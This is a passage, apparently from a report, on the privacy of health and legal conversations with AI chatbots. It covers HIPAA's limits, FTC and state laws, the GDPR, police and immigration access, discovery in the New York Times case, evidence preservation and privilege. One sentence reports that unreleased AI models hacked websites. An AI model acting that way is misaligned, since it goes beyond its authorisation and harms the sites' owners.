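Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a person deciding whether to send a detail can't calculate the risk. They can still rate it by asking how likely a particular person is to read the detail, how severe the result would be, and how much of the damage could be reversed.

The likelihood of exposure depends heavily on the user's habits. Someone who never shares a link to a chat can't have that link indexed, and someone without browser extensions can't have chats collected by one. The severity depends more on who reads the text than on the condition. Health details differ most from financial ones in that a person can't replace their medical history after a leak, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card.

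Suppose a 24-year-old warehouse worker takes dolutegravir for HIV and wants to know whether he can also take an antacid. He lives with his parents, who don't know about his diagnosis and would probably throw him out if they did. He asks an AI assistant on the family laptop, where the browser keeps him logged in, and mentions his diagnosis, his employer and his town.

| Who might read it | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility |
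|---|---|---|---|
| A parent using the laptop | High, because the account is open | High, because he could lose his home | None, because they can't unlearn it |
| A blackmailer with his password | Low, but higher if the laptop has malware | High, because the threat could involve both his parents and his job | Very little, because paying doesn't destroy the copy |
| His employer, through a search engine | Very low unless he shares the chat | Medium, because dismissing him for HIV would be illegal but hard to prove | Little, because removing the page doesn't remove copies |
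| A company that buys the provider | Low in any one year | Low if it only runs the service, higher if it sells the data | Little, because the new owner might refuse to delete it |

These ratings should not be multiplied into a single score, because it would look more exact than the guesses behind it. It is better to start with any reader who could cause severe and permanent harm, then look for the easiest way to make that person less likely to see the conversation. Here that reader is his parent, and the remedy is to ask on his own locked phone and delete the question from the account open on the laptop. If he had worried about hackers first, he would have chosen a stronger password, which does not protect an account when the browser is already logged in.

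He should then leave out details that don't affect the answer, such as his employer and town. He doesn't need to mention HIV either, because the question "Can someone taking dolutegravir use an antacid containing magnesium?" should get the same advice, which is to take the drug at least two hours before the antacid or six hours after it. But he does have to name the drug, and anyone who looks it up will learn what it treats, so for this question his choice of device protects him more than his wording does.

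## Finding which health-privacy law applies

When a health conversation is leaked or passed to someone else, the user's legal position depends more on who holds the text than on how sensitive it is. Four questions, asked in order, settle most cases: who holds the data, in what role, where the user lives, and what the provider promised. Suppose a woman has a lab report showing hepatitis C virus in her blood and raised liver enzymes. A strict federal law governs the report in her hospital's system but does not cover a copy she uploads to a chatbot.

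### Why HIPAA stops at the upload

HIPAA protects health information only when certain organisations hold it. These are "covered entities" (health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process insurance claims) and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient records for them.

HIPAA stops protecting a patient's record once a hospital sends it, at her request, to an app whose maker is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explained this in 2019 in *Does a HIPAA covered entity bear liability*. The hospital isn't liable if the app later has a breach. HIPAA also doesn't protect a file the patient uploads to such an app herself, because it doesn't bind patients either.

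Christakis points out that none of the five consumer health products launched in early 2026 operates as a covered entity. The companies' wording can obscure this. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic described Claude for Healthcare as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure" and that OpenAI said its healthcare products for businesses "support" compliance. Neither company claimed that its consumer health tool follows HIPAA. "HIPAA-ready" can mean that a hospital could use an assistant lawfully under the right contract, but that gives no rights to someone who signs up at home.

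A hospital that wants to use an assistant with patient records needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the assistant's provider to HIPAA's rules. If the assistant then discloses a record improperly, the hospital may be liable too. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* warns healthcare providers that HIPAA can cover a chatbot on one account but not on another, and that they need an agreement even when they use the chatbot for treatment. A doctor could break the law by pasting the woman's report into a personal ChatGPT account, though the woman can freely paste it into her own.

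A product's brand name doesn't show whether HIPAA applies either. Morgan Lewis' *Health Apps and HIPAA* describes a developer that makes one version of an app for a health plan and sells another directly to consumers. HIPAA covers the health plan's version, but not the consumer version if the developer keeps the two sets of data apart. A user should check whether her hospital or insurer supplied the assistant or she chose it herself.

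Uploading a whole medical record also exposes more than a referral would. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that a doctor referring a patient with a breast mass would send the surgeon the scans, pathology and relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. A patient who uploads everything also takes that psychiatric record outside HIPAA.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

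Where HIPAA doesn't apply, federal consumer law still protects users in every US state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive, and breaking a privacy promise can be deceptive. A provider's privacy promises therefore have some legal force, even though users never negotiated them.

For example, the FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2020 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, gave Facebook, Google and other advertising platforms details of its users' medicines and health conditions, along with their contact information, after promising to keep such data private. In 2023 GoodRx settled and paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, which goes to the government rather than to the patients.

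The penalty was for breaking a second set of rules, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*. It requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users and the FTC about a breach. If the breach affects at least 500 people in a state, they must also tell the media there. A breach includes any disclosure the user didn't authorise, so a company can commit one without being hacked. The FTC has said since 2009 that a clause buried in a long privacy policy doesn't give users a meaningful choice about sharing.

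The FTC updated its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024. Companies must notify users within 60 days of discovering a breach and tell them who obtained the data, according to the FTC's announcement. This could help people whose chats were leaked trace the source.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a general-purpose assistant. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues final rule to expand scope of the Health Breach Notification* explains that the service must relate "more than tangentially to health". The record must also be able to draw information from several sources, and the user must control it or be the person it mainly serves. ChatGPT's health feature seems to meet these conditions because it combines hospital records with data from Apple Health.

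It is harder to say whether the FTC's breach notification rule covers an ordinary chat. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't, because health care accounts for only a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages. The FTC could reply that OpenAI advertises how many millions of people use ChatGPT for health. The answer matters for leaks like the one at Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that exposed messages about suicide. If the rule doesn't cover such an app, it gives users no right to be told about a leak.

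The FTC has also rarely enforced the rule. It could do so from February 2010 but brought its first case, against GoodRx, 13 years later. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the 2024 update. In September 2026 the agency withdrew an earlier policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps, saying in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* that the 2024 update had superseded it. CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that, according to an FTC spokesperson, the 2024 rule still covers health apps. Some readers had taken the withdrawal to mean that these apps no longer had to report breaches.

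### The 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. The agency confirmed it was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Privacy is a small part of the FTC's inquiry. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and mainly concerns security incidents and safeguards, after unreleased models hacked websites. But the FTC also requested marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, which its staff could use to compare what the companies told users with what they did. The GoodRx case was based on that kind of comparison.

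On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before any lawsuit. They do not establish that any of these companies misused health conversations, and they give users no new protection while the inquiry continues.

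### What Washington State adds

Some states go further than federal consumer law by setting rules that apply whatever a company has promised. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), for example, covers companies of any size that do business in the state or aim their products at people there, but excludes patient records that HIPAA already protects. When a patient uploads her lab report to a chatbot, HIPAA no longer protects the uploaded copy, but the Washington law can.

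The law defines health data very broadly, to include symptoms, measurements, medicines, test results and health facts that a company infers from other information. If a provider inferred from a user's request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator that she has diabetes, and recorded this, the inference would be covered. The law also defines a health care service as any service that helps someone "learn about" their health, which could include an assistant that explains a blood test.

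A company may collect health data only with the person's consent or as far as needed to provide something they asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data, unless sharing is also needed for the service. Consent must be specific and opt-in, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

Under these rules, a chatbot can process the woman's lab report because she asked for an explanation of it. Training a future model on the report isn't necessary to explain it, so that use seems to require her consent. A training setting that is on by default is hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless the provider first removes enough detail that nobody could reasonably link the text to her.

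The law is stricter when people upload someone else's report. The exception for necessary processing applies only if the request comes from the person the data is about. If a daughter asks a chatbot about her father's scan, then on a literal reading the provider needs the father's consent, which it rarely has any way to get.

Users can ask a company to delete their health data. The company normally has 45 days to do so, or up to six months for copies in backups. It must also pass the request to everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete it too. Selling health data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year.

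Washington's law doesn't stop a sale like Character.AI's, because it doesn't count a transfer of data as a sale if the buyer takes over a company's assets in a merger or bankruptcy and complies with the same duties. The new owner could therefore receive Washington users' health conversations without their permission, but those users could ask it to delete them.

Both the attorney general and private individuals can sue over violations of Washington's My Health My Data Act, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025). Private individuals must sue under the state's general consumer protection law, which makes their cases harder to win because it requires an injury to the plaintiff's "business or property". Someone who lost a job after a leak might qualify if she could prove the connection, but someone whose family learned of her addiction might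 have no claim under that law, even if she suffered more.

### Health data in the EU and the UK

In Europe, the law that applies depends much less on whether a hospital or a technology company holds the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Article 9 of the GDPR puts health data in a special category, alongside data about religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. It forbids organisations from using such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the special category includes facts someone can infer from other data. UK courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

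For a consumer chatbot, the most obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. For health data she must also express it clearly, for example by ticking a box beside a statement of what the company will do with her medical information. A pre-ticked box or a general "I agree" to the terms of service isn't enough.

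A company can often use ordinary data, such as an email address, because it needs the data to provide a service. Article 9 has no equivalent exception for consumer services, so the GDPR is stricter here than Washington's law. This is a practical problem for providers of general-purpose assistants, who can't know in advance which conversations will turn to health. Asking every new user for explicit consent might solve the problem for the user's own data, but it would not cover a father whose daughter uploads his scan.

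The GDPR also affects which products Europeans can use. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK because local rules required extra compliance work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*. The version OpenAI launched in July was for US users only.

Christakis argues that the obstacle is the connection to medical records rather than the added privacy. Collecting records on a large scale raises the problem under Article 9 of the GDPR. It may also bring the product under EU medical device rules, and the product would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The products' design is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the GDPR, which require companies to collect no more data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. These products work better the more data they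 collect, and only Perplexity published even partial details of how long it keeps the data.

Companies could store health chats separately and promise not to train on them without facing any of these obstacles. Christakis therefore thinks they could have offered those protections worldwide first and added medical records later where the law allowed. Europeans got neither the protections nor the records feature, though they ask chatbots about their health anyway. His reading of the law is persuasive, but the companies have given few details of their reasons, and commercial convenience may have mattered too.

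### One lab report in four situations

The woman with hepatitis C can view her report in the hospital's portal or upload it to an assistant she chose herself. The table compares the portal with the same consumer chatbot used in three places.

| | US hospital portal | Chatbot in Texas | Chatbot in Washington State | Chatbot in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | HIPAA | FTC rules and Texas privacy law | FTC rules and My Health My Data Act | GDPR |
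| What lets the holder use the report | Treatment, payment and running the hospital | Her consent | Her consent, or her request for an explanation | Usually her explicit consent |
| Sale to an advertiser | Only with her written authorisation | Only with her consent | Only with a signed authorisation naming the buyer | Only with her explicit consent |
| Deletion at her request | No general right | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, including backups and copies held by others | Yes, with exceptions |
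| Whether she can sue under that law | No, but she can complain to HHS | No, but the state attorney general can | Yes, if she lost money or property | Yes, including for distress |

The hospital portal is weaker on deletion. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have a record deleted, because hospitals need to keep medical histories. The portal's advantage is that the hospital's duties under HIPAA apply whatever the woman clicked, and would still apply if the hospital changed its privacy policy.

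Texas law offers more protection than the usual warnings about chatbots and HIPAA suggest. Since July 2024, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act has required most larger companies to get consent before using sensitive data, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. Its definition of sensitive data includes data that reveals a health diagnosis, which is a narrower standard than Washington's. The positive virus test would qualify, but the liver enzyme reading on its own might not. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem.

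For legal questions, the Texas law can protect more information than Washington's health law. It treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive data, so it could cover a message about an expired visa even if the message contains no health information. In the EU, the GDPR separately restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences. Health-privacy laws otherwise do little for someone who describes an arrest or a dispute with a landlord.

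The table also makes state borders look clearer than they are. Washington's law protects state residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, and it defines "collect" to include any processing. It could therefore cover a Texan who uploads her report while visiting Seattle. She could also argue that it covers an upload from home to an assistant from Microsoft, which is based in Washington, but she would have to show that the company processed her data there.

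In Germany, the woman could complain to a data protection authority without hiring a lawyer, and the authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. She could also claim compensation for distress, which Washington's consumer law doesn't provide, but she would have to prove that a violation caused the distress.

### Whether existing consumer law is enough

The case for relying on existing US law is that regulators can use it now, without a new statute for each new product. In July 2026 the FTC and authorities in California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it shared health information with advertising platforms while telling patients it would stay private, according to Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims*. The claims remain unproven, and Hughes's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive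 billing practices* (2026) reports that the company calls them "baseless". When the FTC withdrew its policy statement on health apps, it cited the case as evidence that health privacy remained a priority.

Critics object that this protection depends too heavily on what companies choose to promise. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, said in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time. Cohen accepts that contract law, fraud law and some state privacy laws may still help. But he warns that companies change their terms, and that some have tried to apply the changes to data they already held.

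Geoghegan's statement goes too far for users in Washington or Texas, where state law imposes duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its terms. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), reposted from the news site Startup Fortune, similarly claims that a hospital can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, while OpenAI faces no such federal constraint. But OpenAI says it doesn't sell personal data, so the FTC could sue if it secretly did. The critics are right, though, that no general federal rule would stop OpenAI from openly withdrawing that promise and then selling data it collects afterwards.

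The FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI has weakened its promise about training on health conversations. A woman who connected her records in August, under the stronger promise, could therefore have grounds for complaint if OpenAI used her August conversations for training. Someone who joined in December, under terms that openly allow training, would have a much weaker case. Neither could sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it.

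Existing consumer law works better against a company that misleads its users than against one that clearly states, in terms of service few of them read, that it may use their data however it likes. One proposal for closing this gap is to extend HIPAA to chatbots.

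## How police, immigration authorities and opposing parties obtain conversations

Privacy laws mostly restrict what a company may do with a conversation for its own purposes. Nearly all make an exception for court orders, so a provider barred from selling a chat to an advertiser can still give it to the police. Someone who wants a chat as evidence can also go to the user instead, whose phone or laptop may give access to the whole chat history. The table shows the main routes in the US.

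| Route | What it requires | Whether the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a phone or computer | The owner's consent or a warrant | Usually |
| Border officers search a phone | No warrant | Usually |
| Police ask the provider for conversations | A warrant | Usually, unless the law requires secrecy |
| An agency asks the provider for account details | A subpoena | Usually, unless the law requires secrecy |
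| An opponent in a lawsuit asks the user | A request for relevant material | Yes |
| An opponent in a lawsuit asks the provider | A subpoena | Usually |
| The provider reports the user | The provider's own decision | Perhaps only when the police arrive |

### Searches of phones and computers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally lets people refuse a search of their phone unless the police have a warrant. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. But most people consent when the police ask, Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

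Police suspected a university student in Missouri of damaging 17 parked cars. He let them search his phone, and they found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

The rules are looser at the US border, where officers can search a phone without a warrant. Under a 2018 US Customs and Border Protection policy, they may look only at what is stored on the device. That should exclude conversations stored only on a provider's servers, but an app may keep recent ones on the phone. Officers can turn away a foreign visitor who won't unlock a phone. They can't refuse entry to a US citizen for the same reason, though they may keep the phone.

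### Requests to the provider

Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses account details such as a name or email address in response to a subpoena, but requires a warrant or the equivalent for conversations. Many US agencies, including those that enforce immigration law, can issue a subpoena without going to a judge. Account details alone can be enough to identify the user in a conversation that an agency already has.

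Police who don't yet have a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for 90 more. If the user later deletes a chat, the police can still get the preserved copy. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone.

Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish company, which requires Irish authorities to obtain an order authorised by a judge. Police elsewhere normally have to ask for such an order through their own governments. The UK falls outside this arrangement, and since 2022 an agreement with the US has let British authorities send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American providers.

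OpenAI receives few government requests, but the number is growing fast. The table combines two of OpenAI's half-yearly reports with the latest totals from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed conversations from 84 accounts, up from 17 a year earlier. It also disclosed account details for 307 accounts. It refused or could not meet some requests, and disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests.

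Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same half-year. It provided data in response to both requests for conversations, which covered eight accounts, and to seven of the 20 requests for account details.

These totals exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of ordinary requests for conversations.

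More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, so a typical user is very unlikely to be the subject of one of these requests. But the figures don't include phone searches, lawsuits or cases in which the provider itself contacts the police.

### Reports by the provider

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and sends some of them to human reviewers. If a reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company reports the user to the police. It won't disclose how often it does so.

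In May 2026, the FBI told police in Florida about one such report. A man had spent months describing to ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and the police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty to charges based on both sets of messages and received eight years' probation. OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who said he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian police arrested him.

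Such reports may become more common, because OpenAI has promised to flag more conversations. The company had banned the account of the alleged perpetrator of a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. A lower threshold for reporting could prevent violence. It could also lead to reports about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone and no intention of doing it, though that risk is so far hypothetical.

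Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous, because US law requires providers to report any they find. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic made 15,079. Providers can mistake medical photos for abuse. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had flagged a father who photographed his young son's infected genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A parent who uploads a similar photo to an AI assistant could face the same problem.

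### Requests from the other side in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, discovery lets each side demand relevant material from the other. No judge has to approve a request first, although the other side can object that it is irrelevant or out of proportion to the dispute. A request can cover a user's chat history because the user can open and export it.

People who sue over harm to their mental health are especially exposed because the lawsuit makes their mental health part of the dispute. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, alleging that their apps had caused addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his intimate conversations with ChatGPT, and some entered the public record. In one, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against the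 fourth. His lawyer said the chats did not affect that outcome.

An opponent can also subpoena the provider, but this is harder than getting the chats from the user. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas only from certain California courts, or from elsewhere if a California court has processed them (OpenAI, 2026). It may object if the sender hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user, and it may be unable to find an account from a name or phone number alone.

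### What the Washington Post found

Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations. They described five US cases in enough detail to classify them by type and by how the conversations were obtained, though they did not classify the 12 cases this way.

| Case | Type | How the chats were obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager suing social media companies | Civil | Discovery |
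| Tyre salesman in Michigan sued by a former employer | Civil | A search of his devices, which his lawyer had offered |
| Student in Missouri who damaged cars | Criminal | A phone search, with his consent |
| Man in Florida who threatened his ex-girlfriend | Criminal | OpenAI's report to the FBI |
| Executive in New York accused of fraud | Criminal | A warrant to search his property |

Federal agents seized the executive, Bradley Heppner's, devices from his home, according to NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026). The judge rejected his argument that legal privilege protected his chats with Claude. In four of the five cases, the chats came from the user's side. The article does not attribute any of the five to a warrant served on a provider.

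Twelve is certainly an undercount. OpenAI disclosed conversations from 84 accounts in half a year, so most of the chats that police obtain evidently never reach a news report. Reported cases are also unusual. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors charged a man with two murders and quoted him asking about a body in a dumpster. Reporters are much less likely to notice a diagnosis that one parent uses against the other in a custody case.

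### How a newspaper's lawsuit affected other users

A lawsuit can also affect the conversations of people who are not involved in it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. Her *Order* of 13 May 2025 required the company to keep them, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required deletion. The order applied to ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, its Team plan and many of the businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Enterprise and education customers were exempt, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Ars Technica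 reported that Wang turned down a ChatGPT user who asked to join the case to protect his privacy.

The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). An American who deleted a conversation about an abortion in June 2025 therefore could not rely on OpenAI's usual promise to erase it within 30 days. In October 2025 the company said only a small legal and security team could open these saved chats, and that it was not giving them to the Times.

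A separate dispute concerned chats that users had not deleted. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the two sides later argued over a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the news organisations' work. Wang instead ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. She noted that another court had ordered Anthropic to produce a complete sample of five million records in a music copyright case.

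District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein found users' privacy interests weaker here because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought three safeguards protected it well enough. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists these as cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the lawyers could use the logs.

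Stein's distinction is sound but limited. Nobody secretly recorded these users, but they chose to send their chats to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers, and the theory of contextual integrity treats those as different flows of information. His ruling concerned evidence in a civil case and did not decide whether the police need a warrant for chats.

The number of people affected is probably large. If OpenAI drew the sample at random from 20 billion logs, each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of being selected. Someone with 75 conversations, the median in the histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, would have had about a 7% chance that at least one was included. If 5% of the chats concerned health care, in line with OpenAI's figure for messages, the sample would contain about a million health care chats.

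The practical risk to any one of these people is much lower. OpenAI has complied with the order, but its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. The lawyers are looking for newspaper articles and have no obvious reason to identify a patient. But removing names may not hide who wrote a detailed account of an illness or lawsuit, so users depend heavily on the lawyers obeying the court.

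In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The news organisations also complain that OpenAI removed so much from the first sample that it was unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian report). If they are right, the users in that sample had more protection than the order suggests, but the dispute gives the news organisations a reason to ask for less redaction. In November, the case was awaiting a ruling that could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

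### Criminal records

When a court seals a criminal record, it hides the record from most people who search for it, but the order doesn't cover a description of the same events in a chat. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she must mention a sealed shoplifting conviction when she applies for a nursing licence. To get a useful answer, she gives the charge, the year and the sentence. If her former husband obtains the conversation during a custody dispute, he learns these details even though the court's files would no longer show them to him.

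The chat may also contain more than the record did. A court file might show that prosecutors dropped a charge, while in the chat the person admits doing what the police alleged. None of the cases the Post described involved a sealed record, so this harm is plausible but not documented.

Sealing also offers less protection in immigration matters. US immigration law generally still counts a conviction that a state court has erased, and the citizenship application asks about arrests even if the records are sealed. An applicant who omits an arrest because a court sealed the record may have already described it to an AI assistant.

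### Immigration cases

Small discrepancies can be especially damaging in immigration cases. People seeking asylum in the US normally have to apply within a year of arriving. Suppose a man applies in June 2025 and gives his arrival date as 10 August 2024, but he once told an assistant, "I've been here since May 2024." If he did arrive in May, he missed the deadline. He may have typed the wrong month, but an immigration judge can consider even a minor inconsistency when deciding whether to believe him.

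Other stray statements can have worse consequences. A deliberate lie about an important fact can permanently bar someone from getting a visa or green card, with limited exceptions. Returning without permission after deportation is a federal crime, so mentioning an old removal order could lead to prosecution. In the Berkeley audit, responses from several models included requests for these details.

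Immigration officials could probably get a user's statements to an AI assistant more easily from a phone, or from an angry relative with a screenshot, than from the provider. A warrant for conversations requires evidence of a crime. Overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation, but suspected fraud or illegal re-entry could support a warrant. Immigration judges aren't bound by the ordinary rules of evidence, so a screenshot may be easier to use in their courts than in a criminal court.

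In at least one documented case, Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, Forbes reported in October 2025. An undercover agent had been talking to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who shared some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agency then asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed them. Investigators can therefore use the text of a conversation to find an account, as well as use an account to find conversations.

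That was a criminal investigation and did not concern anyone's immigration status. People fear that chats will be used to refuse a visa or deport someone, but none of the cases described here involved that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't confirm whether it has happened because they don't show which agencies made the requests.

The closest precedent for abortion involves ordinary messages. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and daughter discussed abortion pills, and both later went to jail. Police could also use a warrant to get a conversation with an assistant about the same pills.

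### Why deleting chats can make things worse

People can generally delete their chats until a legal case becomes reasonably foreseeable. From then on, US law requires anyone likely to be involved to keep relevant evidence, including chats. This duty can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. A tenant who receives a letter threatening eviction should assume that it has begun, as should a patient who has decided to sue her surgeon.

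Under the federal rules for civil cases, a judge can act on the loss of electronic evidence if someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and it can't be recovered elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The most severe penalties require proof that the person meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the missing material was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the person who deleted it.

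The woman who slipped in the supermarket admitted in a chat that she had been looking at her phone, and that chat is evidence in her case. If the store obtains it, her compensation may be reduced because she was partly at fault. She could lose the case altogether if she deletes the chat to hide the admission and the store finds out.

During his case, the Michigan salesman asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier, and whether a subpoena would change that. His former employer cited the chats as evidence of tampering. In August 2026, the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

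In a criminal matter, deleting conversations can be a separate offence. Under federal law, someone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started yet. Deletion may not remove the evidence, because the police may already have asked OpenAI to preserve the account.

The duty to preserve evidence applies to companies too. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. OpenAI has accused the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. English courts also expect parties to preserve relevant documents once they contemplate a lawsuit.

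Once a dispute is foreseeable, someone who keeps discussing it in temporary chats or with automatic deletion turned on may be letting evidence disappear, and a judge might not accept automatic deletion as an excuse. It is safer to stop discussing the dispute with the assistant, leave the existing chats alone and ask a lawyer what to keep.

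## Whether legal privilege or work-product protection covers a conversation

In the US, attorney-client privilege and work-product protection may allow someone to withhold saved conversations with an AI assistant. Judges began applying these protections to AI conversations in February 2026 and soon disagreed. People who represent themselves have mostly managed to protect the chats they used to prepare their cases, while those who had a lawyer but consulted a chatbot on their own have been less successful, though not everywhere.

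### What each protection requires

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication if it is between a client and a lawyer, they intend it to be confidential and keep it that way, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice. The privilege applies even if nobody is thinking of suing. The person who claims it must prove each of these three conditions, and courts read the rule narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

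Work-product protection doesn't always require a lawyer. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents only if they were prepared by or for a party or its representative in anticipation of litigation or for trial. An opponent can still get these documents by showing that it substantially needs them and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. The opinions and legal theories of a lawyer or other representative have stronger protection.

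Privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection. A person who tells almost any outsider what a lawyer said waives privilege in that advice. Work-product protection generally survives disclosure unless the person shows the material to an opponent or makes an opponent much more likely to get it. A plaintiff who lets her sister read her notes for trial would probably keep work-product protection for the notes but lose privilege in any legal advice they repeat.

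Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The woman who slipped in the supermarket told a chatbot that she had been looking at her phone. Even if a court protects that chat, the store's lawyer can ask her under oath whether she was looking at her phone, and she must answer truthfully.

Most health conversations fall outside both protections. A man who asks a chatbot about his panic attacks is not consulting a lawyer or preparing a case, so he can't rely on either protection if he later sues over his mental health. Federal courts also recognise a privilege for conversations with a licensed psychotherapist, which a chatbot is not.

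### United States v. Heppner

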